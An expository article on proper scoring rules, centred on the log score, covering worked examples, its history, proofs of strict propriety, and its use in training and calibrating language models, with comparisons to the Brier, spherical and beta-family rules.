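# Log-likelihood of reference answers as a reward: what proper scoring rules give a predictor reason to say

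## Predictors, reference answers and scores

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It takes the forecaster's stated probabilities and the right answer, and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that these formulas began in meteorology, that economists adopted them to find out what people believe, and that statisticians use them to fit models as well as to grade forecasts. The log score, one of the oldest, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the right answer. Statisticians also call it the log-likelihood of that answer.

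Someone rewarded with the log score does best, on average, by stating the probability they believe each answer has. With a simpler reward of one point per correct answer, they would have reason only to name the answer they think most likely.

A predictor may be a person, a statistical model or a language model. In *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012), the predictor quotes a distribution over the possible answers, then the right answer is revealed and the predictor is scored. The reference answer is the one used to compute the score. Often it is what happened, such as rain or no rain. In other cases it is a text that somebody wrote down for the question, such as "Canberra" for a question about the capital of Australia. The score can then only reward agreement with the answer key. If the key has "Sydney" by mistake, a predictor that put 0.99 on Canberra scores badly,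 and a predictor that knew how often keys contain this mistake would have reason to leave some probability on Sydney.

### Stating probabilities and receiving a score

A probability distribution is a list of numbers, one for each possible answer, where none are negative and they add up to one. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has stated the distribution 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. Her log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so she scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it stays dry. The score reaches its maximum of zero only when the predictor gave what happened a probability of one, and it falls without limit as that probability shrinks towards zero. Halving the probability of the right answer always lowers the score by 0.69, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

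Negative pay is harmless because, as Border points out in his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, multiplying every score by a positive constant or adding a fixed amount to all of them leaves the incentives unchanged. An employer could therefore add a base salary. The sign is also a convention. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that most recent work treats the score as a penalty, −ln of the probability, so lower values are better.

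Before the outcome arrives, the predictor can only weigh up what each report would earn on average. This average is the expected score. If the true probabilities are p and the predictor reports q, then

expected score = Σ p(i) × S(q, i),

where the sum runs over the possible answers i, and S(q, i) is the score for having reported q when i turns out to be right. Suppose the forecaster believes in a 70% chance of rain and says so. Her expected log score is 0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.3 × (−1.204), which comes to −0.611. Had she said 90%, hoping to look decisive, the same sum would give −0.765. Had she retreated to 50%, it would give −0.693.

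A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Border's example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper is a flat fee, paid whatever the forecast and whatever the weather, which gives the forecaster no reason to prefer an honest report. The log score is strictly proper. These definitions assume that the predictor cares only about the expected score, and not, for example, about avoiding a very low score.

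### Calibration and sharpness

If the same forecaster says 70% on ten days and it rains on seven of them, her forecasts are calibrated, meaning the stated probability matches the frequency of the event. Her average log score is −0.611, equal to the expected score above. If it rains on only four of the days, her average falls to −0.865, whereas a forecaster who said 40% every day would have averaged −0.673.

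Ten days are too few to judge calibration reliably. Even if the chance of rain is 70% each day and the days are independent, exactly seven wet days occur only about 27% of the time. In practice, people collect a long record, group the forecasts by stated probability, and compare each group with what happened. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) does this for 85 rain forecasts. Brier found that the stated and observed probabilities seemed to be related, but that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale.

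Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on seven days out of ten, a person who never looks at the sky can say 70% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, with an average log score of −0.611. Suppose a colleague says 100% on five of the ten days and 40% on the other five, and it rains on all of the first five and two of the others. He is also calibrated, but his average score is higher, at −0.337, because his forecasts are sharper, meaning closer to 0 and 1. Sharpness is of little use without calibration. Someone who says 95% on all ten days is sharper than the first forecaster but averages −0.935. Brier saw that his own measure, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, depended on both qualities, and remarked that the most useful forecasts are generally those in the extreme classes.

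### Where the idea came from

Weather forecasters attached rough probabilities to their forecasts well before anyone had a sound way of grading them. Border dates the practice to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905, and records that E. B. Garriott, an American critic, complained of its "bewildering complication of uncertainties". By 1950 Brier, at the U.S. Weather Bureau, was worried that forecasters hedged, or played the system. They knew how their employers would grade them, and it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that could not push the forecaster in any undesirable direction, and proposed the squared distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better.

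Brier's worked example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time, 0.44. By the same formula, forecasting no rain with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, despite being right seven times. A forecaster with no skill therefore does better to state the long-run frequency than to always predict the more common outcome with certainty. Brier thought that anyone who forecast only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". His colleagues had tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts for some months. He attributed most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

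It is not clear whether Brier proved that forecasters do best by stating what they believe, though he is usually credited with it. Waghmare and Ziegel say that he showed it, but Border finds the argument hard to follow. Brier explicitly states a narrower result, that a forecaster who must give the same forecast on every occasion does best by stating the observed frequencies. For a forecaster whose opinion changes from day to day, he appeals mostly to experience with the score.

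The log score came from a lecture that the British statistician I. J. Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The text, first published in 1952 and reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, suggests a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions a link with information theory. Border credits Good with the proof that the log score is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the general condition for a rule to be proper, but published no proof with it. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had wanted to work out how to pay a weatherman, given his stated probabilities and the weather that followed, so that he would report his actual subjective probabilities. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised the theorem, and Border cites it for a full proof.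 In the same year the statistician L. J. Savage published a long treatment of how to elicit a person's probabilities on any subject, which used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

### Language models as predictors

A language model is a predictor whose possible answers are texts, and there are too many to list. It therefore assigns probabilities one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities computed for its tokens at each step.

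Suppose the question is who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the reference answer is "Andrew Wiles", and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Andrew" as the first token, 0.95 to "Wiles" after "Andrew", and 0.9 to the special token that ends the answer. The probability of the complete answer is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.513. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the log score is −0.511 − 0.051 − 0.105, or −0.667. Without the end token, the probability would be 0.57, which would include every longer text that starts with "Andrew Wiles". We can compute the score without generating any text by feeding the model the question and the reference answer together and reading off the probability of each answer token.

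Training on a reward means adjusting the model's weights, the very many numbers inside it that determine its probabilities, so that the reward goes up. There are two main ways to do this. When the reference answer is at hand and the model's own token probabilities are the forecast, the log score varies smoothly with the weights. Software can compute its gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the score, and then take a small step that way:

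new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of ln p(reference answer | question).

This fails when the score depends on text that the model must first produce, such as a chain of reasoning or a written "70%". Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so the score cannot be differentiated through it to get a gradient for the weights. Reinforcement learning instead samples several outputs from the model, scores each one with a reward function, and updates the model to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

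Suppose a model is asked for the probability of an event and gives four answers: 30%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The event happens, so the log scores are −1.20, −0.51, −0.22 and −0.05, with an average of −0.50. The update therefore raises the probability of writing "95%" and, somewhat less, of "80%", while lowering that of "30%" and barely changing that of "60%". On this one question, the update pushes the model towards the extreme, whatever the honest probability was. The average update favours the true frequency only over many similar questions, including those where the event does not happen and "95%" scores −3.00.

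The first way of training is also how language models start out. In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained on an enormous body of text, and the token that actually comes next at each position serves as the reference answer. Training maximises the sum of the log scores. Engineers usually describe this as minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed and averaged over tokens. Waghmare and Ziegel note that optimising the log score over a set of data is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most popular method of estimating probability distributions. So a language model has already been trained on the log score, one token at a time, before anyone uses that score as a reward for complete answers.

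### A question with three possible answers

A question has three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It could be about which of three candidates will win an election, or about which of three words comes next after a phrase that recurs throughout a body of text and is followed by those words in those proportions. For a person, the "true" probabilities are usually the ones she believes, since a proper rule gives her reason to report them. For a model in training, they are the frequencies with which the reference answers occur among questions that the model cannot tell apart.

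A predictor that reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C receives −0.693 if the answer is A, −1.204 if it is B and −1.609 if it is C. Its expected log score is −1.030. If it exaggerates its confidence in A and reports 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it receives −0.223 in the half of cases where A is right and −2.303 otherwise, so its expected score drops to −1.263. A predictor that reports one third for each answer has an expected score of −1.099, so on this question spreading probability evenly lowers the expected score less than exaggerating does.

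## Why the log score rewards a whole distribution

On the question with answers A, B and C, a predictor lost points on average both by exaggerating its confidence and by spreading its probability evenly. The proof below shows that no other report scores higher on average than 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### The proof

The proof relies on the fact that ln x is never more than x − 1 and equals it only at x = 1. On a graph, the line y = x − 1 touches the curve y = ln x at that point and lies above it everywhere else.

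Let p be the true probabilities and q any report. The difference between the expected log score of q and that of an honest report is

Σ p(i) ln q(i) − Σ p(i) ln p(i) = Σ p(i) ln [q(i)/p(i)].

Replacing each logarithm with the larger quantity q(i)/p(i) − 1 gives

Σ p(i) ln [q(i)/p(i)] ≤ Σ p(i) [q(i)/p(i) − 1] = Σ q(i) − Σ p(i) = 1 − 1 = 0.

So no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A tie requires every ratio q(i)/p(i) to equal 1, which makes q the honest report, so the log score is strictly proper. This result is Gibbs' inequality. It also holds when some answers are impossible, because those answers drop out of the sum on the left and any probability put on them is wasted. A report that gives zero probability to a possible answer has an expected score of minus infinity.

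A second proof considers shifting a little probability from one answer to another. The slope of ln q is 1/q, so adding a little probability to answer i raises the expected score at a rate of p(i)/q(i). For the exaggerated report of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this rate is 0.625 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Moving one percentage point from A to B therefore raises the expected score by about 0.02. Such shifts stop raising the score only when the rate is the same for every answer. Since p and q both add up to one, that common rate must be 1, so q equals p. The common rate is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. Parry and colleagues similarly use a multiplier to search for proper rules for continuous quantities.

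### Entropy and regret

An honest predictor's expected log score is Σ p(i) ln p(i). With the sign reversed, this is the Shannon entropy of the distribution, which measures uncertainty about the answer. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. For three answers the maximum is ln 3, or 1.099, and the example's entropy is 1.030. An honest predictor can therefore score badly because the question is hard. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, caution that competing forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same situations.

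The regret, meaning the expected score lost by reporting q when p is true, is

Σ p(i) ln [p(i)/q(i)].

If outcomes follow the distribution p and the predictor reports q, the expected log score is minus the entropy of p, minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p. The predictor can change only the divergence, so training a model to raise its average log score is the same as training it to lower this divergence.

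In the example, a report of one third for each answer has a regret of 0.069, and a report of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a regret of 0.233. Putting 0.98 on A and 0.01 on each of the others gives an expected score of −2.31 and a regret of 1.28. Small distortions lower the expected score very little. Reporting 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 has a regret of only 0.005, and doubling the distortion, to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, raises the regret about fourfold, to 0.020.

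The divergence is not symmetric. If 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 were the truth and the predictor reported 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would lose 0.60, less than half the loss from the opposite mistake. That loss is larger because the overconfident predictor gives B and C a probability of only 0.01 each, even though one of them is right half the time.

### Three rewards for the same question

Dropping the logarithm changes which report is best. The probability reward is q(i) when i is the right answer, so its expected value is Σ p(i)q(i). Reporting p honestly gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, while putting all the probability on A gives 0.5. The accuracy reward is 1 if the predictor names the right answer and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.5 for naming A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. To compare all three rewards in one table, we assume the predictor names the answer it gave the highest probability.

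| Report for A, B and C | Expected log score | Expected probability reward | Expected accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | −1.03 | 0.380 | 0.5 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | −1.09 | 0.335 | 0.5 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −2.31 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | minus infinity | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Under the probability reward, each percentage point on A adds 0.005 to the expected reward, however many A already has. A point on B adds only 0.003, so the predictor always gains by moving it to A. Under the log score, each further point on A adds less than the one before, so eventually a point adds more on B than on A.

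Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that, with two possible answers, the best report under the probability reward gives probability 1 to the more likely one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 51% should therefore report 100%. Wilson (2008), in a conference abstract on weather forecasts, notes that linear scores of this kind are appealingly simple but not proper.

The accuracy reward is proper, but not strictly proper. An honest report does as well as any other, but so does every report that gives A the highest probability, so the predictor has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.34 or 1. Brehmer and Gneiting defend its propriety against blog posts that had called it improper, while agreeing that it has serious limitations as a measure of performance. They also show that the accuracy reward can be derived from the probability reward. The scorer takes a forecaster's honest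 probabilities, finds the report that would maximize her expected probability reward, and scores her as if she had made that report. She then has nothing to gain by distorting her forecast, because the scorer has already distorted it in her favor.

For a language model that samples its answers, the link is even closer. If the model gives answer i with probability q(i), it is right with probability Σ p(i)q(i), which is the expected probability reward. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one therefore has its optimum at a model that always gives A. (What this does to guessing in language models comes up later, with stated confidence.)

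Other functions of the probability also distort the report, though less severely. If the reward is the square root of q(i), the best report is proportional to the squares of the true probabilities, here 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Shuford and colleagues with a 1966 proof that, with more than two answers, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the correct one. The argument about shifting probability shows why. For a reward f(q), reporting the true probabilities can be best only if p(i) × f′(p(i)) is the same for every answer, where f′ is the slope of f. With three or more answers, this holds for every true distribution only if the slope is a constant divided by the probability, which makes f logarithmic.

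### The distribution and the answer a user sees

A model that has reached the optimum under the log score gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but a user normally wants one answer. If the software always returns A, it is right 50% of the time. If it draws an answer at random using these probabilities, it is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, of the time, because it sometimes draws B or C when A is correct. The log score is the same in both cases because it is calculated from the model's probabilities, not from the answer the software returns. Whoever runs the model still has to choose how to turn those probabilities into an answer.

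So accuracy alone reveals little about a model's probabilities. A model that put all its probability on A would also be right 50% of the time, with either method. The honest model's sampled answers are less accurate, but someone who draws ten of them will probably see that B and C are plausible too.

Users can also choose something in between by adjusting the temperature T, a setting in most language models that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the model samples from its own distribution, and as T approaches zero, its chance of picking the most probable answer approaches one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities in the example become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, which is also the distribution that maximizes the expected square-root reward, and sampled answers are right 42% of the time.

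Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, can miss the most probable answer when answers have several tokens. Suppose a model asked for a city or state gives "New" a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "Boston" 0.35. After "New", it gives "York" and "Jersey" 0.5 each. Greedy decoding then produces "New York" or "New Jersey", each with a probability of 0.20, even though "Boston" has 0.35.

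The best decision can depend on the probabilities of all the outcomes, not only on which is most likely. In decision theory, the best action is the one with the smallest expected loss, which Parry and colleagues call a Bayes act. Suppose candidates A, B and C have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning an election, and one-dollar tickets on them pay $1.50, $3 and $6 respectively. The expected payouts are 75 cents, 90 cents and $1.20, so the best ticket to buy is the one on C, the least likely winner. Someone who knows only that A is the favourite cannot work this out.

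### What counts as the true distribution

The proof treats p as given, but the probability of an answer depends on the information the predictor has. Waghmare and Ziegel include a version of the theorem for predictors that receive information before they forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, such a predictor maximizes its expected score only by reporting the distribution of the answer given that information.

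Suppose that half of the questions in the example carry a clue that favours A. The probabilities of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 with the clue, and 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35 without it, so their averages over all questions are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Whether or not a predictor can see the clue, it gets its best expected score by honestly reporting calibrated probabilities. If it cannot see the clue, it reports the averages every time, and its expected score is −1.030. If it can, it reports the probabilities that apply to each question, and its expected score is −0.660.

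The uninformed predictor is like the person who says 70% every morning without looking at the sky. Meteorologists call a forecast that quotes the historical frequency climatological, and Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as "calibrated by construction" but often lacking in sharpness. Under the log score, the uninformed predictor scores 0.370 less per question than the one that sees the clue. This gives a predictor reason to look for the clue and use it, but a predictor without access to it can score as well as its information allows and still give 50% to answers that a better-informed one could nearly rule out.

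### Predictors that fall short of the optimum

The theorem compares the honest report with every other conceivable report. A model in training can give only the forecasts that some setting of its weights produces, and training may stop well before the best of those. Under these limits, optimising a proper score does not always produce calibrated forecasts, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They quote the folk belief that it does from the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library.

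Their counterexample uses logistic regression, a simple model in which the probability of a "yes" follows an S-shaped curve as the input x increases. Half of the cases are "no", with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The answer is therefore always "no" below −1 and always "yes" above 1, and the two are equally common in between. No logistic curve can match these steps exactly. The curve with the best expected log score gives a probability of about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true frequency is 0.5, and about 0.90 at x = 1.5, where it is 1. The same family includes a perfectly calibrated model, which gives a probability of 0.5 for every x. Optimising the log score selects the miscalibrated curve instead, because it carries more information about the answer and so scores better.

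Błasiok and colleagues then identify a condition that does guarantee calibration. For yes-or-no questions, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no fixed correction to its stated probabilities, such as replacing every 70% with 60%, would improve its expected score under a strictly proper rule. This holds for each stated probability separately. If the event happens 70% of the time when the predictor says 70%, propriety guarantees that no other number would have a better expected score. If it happens 60% of the time, replacing 70% with 60% would raise the expected score. A calibrated predictor may still be far from the best possible one, since the condition covers only changes that depend only on its stated probability.

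They also prove an approximate version. To measure calibration error, they take the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated probability, multiply it by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies only gradually with the forecast, and average over all cases. The error is the largest average that any such weighting can produce. For the log score, with corrections that also vary gradually,

2 × (calibration error)² ≤ largest possible gain from correction ≤ 4 × calibration error.

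Both the weights and the corrections here vary with the log-odds of the forecast, ln[v/(1 − v)] for a stated probability v. A predictor that always assigns 70% to events that happen 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.1. Correcting it to 60% raises its average log score by 0.0226, just above the lower limit of 0.02. Conversely, if no gradual correction can raise the average log score by more than 0.005, the calibration error is at most 0.05.

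This result suggests why large neural networks are often well calibrated even when their predictions are far from the true probabilities. A network needs only a few extra layers to apply a gradual correction to its own output, so if such a correction would improve the score, further training should produce it. Logistic regression cannot do this. Błasiok and colleagues offer this explanation as a heuristic, not a theorem about how networks train. It fits some of the history. An earlier generation of image classifiers learned small training sets almost perfectly, so their training scores were a poor guide to their scores on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. Current models train on so much data that their scores on training data and new data are nearly the same.

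Later work has replaced parts of the heuristic with guarantees for particular methods. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training on a finite sample with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the fitted function. With the squared loss, the calibration error on the training data is at most the square root of λ plus the amount by which training missed its optimum. On new data, the bound has further terms that grow with the complexity of the model class and shrink with the number of examples. Even with perfect optimisation, λ = 0.01 only guarantees a training calibration error of at most 0.1, which is the error of the predictor that gives 70% when it should give 60%. The bound also assumes that the model class contains every gradually corrected version of its members. Fujisawa and Futami prove that this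 assumption often fails, including for some standard methods with more than one input. For those methods they can still give a guarantee, but it improves more slowly with data. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) instead bounds the calibration error on the training data by how steeply the loss would still fall if the predictions could move freely. It applies this result to boosted decision trees, kernel boosting and two-layer networks, which are all much simpler than a language model.

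A predictor partway through training can have two kinds of error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. For the log score, the loss is the score with its sign reversed. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible correction of the stated probabilities. The forecaster who said 70% on ten days and saw rain on four had an average loss of 0.865. Of that, 0.192 was calibration error, which she would have removed by saying 40% every day. The other 0.673 was refinement error, which she could have reduced only by telling wet days from dry ones.

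Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error while training an image classifier, and found that the two were lowest at different times. Engineers commonly keep the version of a model with the best score on held-out data, but in this case that version was a compromise, neither the best calibrated nor the best at telling images apart. They propose stopping when refinement error is lowest, then repairing the calibration by fitting a single temperature on held-out data. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so the accuracy of the top answer stays the same. Across several kinds of model and data, their method gave a lower loss on new examples than the usual one.

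Language models pose a further difficulty because pretraining scores tokens, while users care whether an answer's meaning is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and had another language model group those that meant the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked how often that group was correct. Suppose it is correct 60% of the time when its share is 70%. The model could then improve its log score by making every wording in that group somewhat less likely, and they argue that ordinary pretraining should already have made such a simple improvement. The link between calibration and the absence of such improvements is fully proved, but the claim that pretraining finds them is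 an assumption with partial support.

To make the improvement, the model must also predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. That is feasible for a short answer but much harder when the answer depends on a chain of thought not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models, which have had only pretraining, to be well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They did not expect good calibration after a chain of thought, or from models trained further to follow instructions, for which the log score is no longer the only objective. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

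## The log score beside the Brier, spherical and beta rules

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and the log score is only one of them. The two best-known alternatives use the whole reported distribution, including the probabilities of answers that turned out to be wrong. For a report q and a right answer i, with sums over all the answers j, they are

negative Brier score = 2q(i) − Σ q(j)² − 1,

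spherical score = q(i) / √(Σ q(j)²).

The Brier score is Brier's squared distance with its sign reversed. The spherical score came from psychology, where Roby introduced it in 1964, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Both modify the probability reward q(i) to remove its incentive to exaggerate. The Brier score subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared probabilities, and the spherical score divides by the square root of that sum. Since the sum grows as a report becomes more concentrated, exaggerating no longer raises the predictor's expected score.

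When the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reporting 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a regret of 0.233 under the log score, 0.140 under the Brier score and 0.063 under the spherical score. Reporting one third for each has regrets of 0.069, 0.047 and 0.039. Exaggerating therefore has the larger regret under all three rules in this example. The rules differ much more when some of the probabilities are close to zero.

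### A convex function behind every proper rule

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest predictor when the true distribution is p. G(p) is Σ p(j) ln p(j) for the log score, Σ p(j)² − 1 for the negative Brier score, and √(Σ p(j)²) for the spherical score. All three functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it.

Every proper rule has a convex function of this kind, and every convex function produces a proper rule. McCarthy and Savage established this for a finite list of answers, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit Gneiting and Raftery with the version for outcomes of any kind, which appeared in 2007. Leaving aside technical conditions about infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it has the form

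S(q, i) = G(q) + g(i) − Σ q(j) g(j),

where G is convex and g(j) is the slope of G at q in the direction of answer j. It is strictly proper when G is strictly convex, so that its graph has no flat stretches.

To see why such a rule is proper, average the formula over the true probabilities. The expected score of reporting q is

G(q) + Σ [p(j) − q(j)] g(j),

which is the height, at p, of the flat surface that touches the graph of G at q. A convex graph never passes below such a surface, so the expected score is at most G(p), the score for honesty. The converse is just as short. For any fixed report, the expected score is a weighted average of its scores on the various answers, so it changes linearly with p. Under a proper rule, honesty earns the highest of these linear functions at every p, and the highest of a set of linear functions is always convex.

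For the log score, the slope of Σ q(j) ln q(j) in the direction of answer j is ln q(j) + 1. Putting this into the formula gives

Σ q(j) ln q(j) + ln q(i) + 1 − Σ q(j) [ln q(j) + 1] = ln q(i),

because the probabilities add up to one. For the Brier score the slope is 2q(j), and the formula becomes

Σ q(j)² − 1 + 2q(i) − 2Σ q(j)² = 2q(i) − Σ q(j)² − 1.

The spherical score follows in the same way from a slope of q(j)/√(Σ q(k)²).

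The regret is the gap between the graph and the flat surface. For the Brier score, this is the squared distance between p and q, which is the same whichever of the two is the truth. For the spherical score, it depends on the angle between the two distributions, treated as vectors, so a report pointing in nearly the right direction loses little. The log score's regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares ratios of probabilities rather than differences, so it is far more sensitive to probabilities near zero.

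### Yes-or-no questions and the beta family

With two outcomes, a report is a single number q, the probability of a yes. The convex function is then a curve, and its curvature at each probability t, written w(t), acts as a weight. Apart from added constants, every proper rule has the form

score if yes = −∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = q to 1,

score if no = −∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to q.

Waghmare and Ziegel attribute this result to Schervish, who published it in 1989. It can be illustrated with fruit growers who each have a crop worth $1 and can protect it from frost for t dollars, where t varies by grower. Each grower buys protection if the forecast probability of frost is above t. If frost comes, every grower with t above the forecast loses $1 when protection would have cost t, an avoidable loss of 1 − t. If there is no frost, every grower with t below the forecast has spent t unnecessarily.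 The score is minus the total avoidable loss, where w(t) is the number of growers with cost t.

The regret for reporting q when the truth is p comes only from growers whose costs lie between the two numbers:

regret = ∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, between q and p.

Parry and colleagues make the more general point that almost any decision problem yields a proper rule if you choose the best action for the stated forecast and then score the forecast by the result of that action. The accuracy reward is the case in which every grower has a cost of 50 cents, so no grower would act differently on a forecast of 90% than on one of 60%.

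A constant weight of 2 gives the negative Brier score in its common yes-or-no form, −(1 − q)² for a yes and −q² for a no. This is half the size of Brier's original, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes. A weight of 1/[t(1 − t)] gives the log score, ln q for a yes and ln(1 − q) for a no. Both belong to the beta family, whose weights have the shape of a beta distribution:

w(t) = t^(a − 1) × (1 − t)^(b − 1).

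Setting a = b = 0 gives the log score, and a = b = 1 gives the Brier score, up to a factor of 2. With a = b = ½, the score for a yes is √(q(1 − q)) − arccos √q. Its treatment of small probabilities lies between those of the other two. The spherical score is outside the beta family. Its weight, [t² + (1 − t)²]^(−3/2), is greatest at 50%.

Unequal values of a and b suit cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen argued in a 2005 working paper that people should choose a rule for yes-or-no events on this basis. If missing a frost is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting when the probability of frost exceeds 10%. With a = 2 and b = 10, the weight peaks at exactly 10% and is about 40 times the weight at 50%. The rule remains strictly proper, but most of its regret comes from errors that could change the decision.

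### Rare events and forecasts of zero

The table compares a forecaster's regret for reporting 40% when the true probability is 50% with her regret for reporting 0.1% when it is 1%. Each rule's scale is arbitrary, so the useful comparison is between the two regrets under the same rule.

| Rule for a yes-or-no question | Regret, 40% for 50% | Regret, 0.1% for 1% | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
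| Log | 0.0204 | 0.0141 | minus infinity |
| Beta, a = b = ½ | 0.0101 | 0.00072 | −1.57 |
| Negative Brier | 0.0100 | 0.000081 | −1 |
| Spherical | 0.0137 | 0.000041 | 0 |

Under the log score, the two mistakes have regrets of similar size. Under the Brier score, the first mistake's regret is about 123 times the second's. Brier regret depends on the difference between the stated and true probabilities, and 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point. But for someone deciding whether to insure a dam, a tenfold error in the chance of failure may matter far more than the difference between 40% and 50% on a close election.

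The Brier score can still distinguish forecasters on rare events. Suppose a test consists entirely of independent events with a 1% chance, and an honest forecaster competes with one who always says 0.1%. The honest forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 1,070 questions under the log score and about 1,960 under the Brier score. The Brier score needs less than twice as many questions because its random variation is small too. It has more trouble when a test mixes rare events with ordinary questions, because an expected difference of 0.000081 per rare event is hard to detect among much larger differences on the other questions.

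In the extreme case, a forecaster reports 0% for an event that has a 1% chance. Her Brier regret is only 0.0001, but her expected log score is minus infinity. If the event happens even once, her average log score stays at minus infinity, however good her other forecasts are. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, consider only distributions that give every outcome some probability, which avoids the problem. They also point out that the entropy of the log score stays finite even though the score has no lower limit. An honest forecaster who gives an event 1% scores −4.61 if it happens, but it happens only once in a hundred times, so it lowers her expected score by just 0.046. Rarer events have even lower scores, but their chances shrink faster, so they lower the expected score by less.

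The log score also has limits in what it can detect. If an event has a chance of one in a million and the forecaster says one in a billion, the regret is about 0.000006. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel cite work by Brehmer and Strokorb showing that, for forecasts of a number, proper rules cannot assess the tails of a distribution. Under weak conditions, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. So a good average log score is not evidence that a predictor gives accurate probabilities to events too rare to appear in the test.

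### The only local rule

The log score ignores how a predictor spread the rest of its probability among the wrong answers. Rules with this property are called local. As Shuford and colleagues had proved in 1966, the log score is the only proper rule of this kind when there are more than two answers. Bernardo's theorem of 1979 also covers local rules that treat some answers differently from others. Such a rule is proper only if it has the form

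S(q, i) = a(i) + λ ln q(i), with λ greater than 0.

The term a(i) can differ between outcomes, but it doesn't depend on the predictor's report, so it doesn't change the predictor's incentives. Waghmare and Ziegel state the result for rules that vary smoothly with the probability.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes, because the probability of what happened fixes the probability of what didn't. The Brier score can then be written as a function of the right answer's probability alone, −[1 − q(i)]², and so can the spherical score. The proof fails at the earlier argument about shifting probability, which required the probability times the slope of the reward to be the same for every answer. For the Brier score in this form, that product is 2q(1 − q), which is the same for q and 1 − q, so the Brier score also meets the requirement. With three or more answers, the products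 are no longer always equal.

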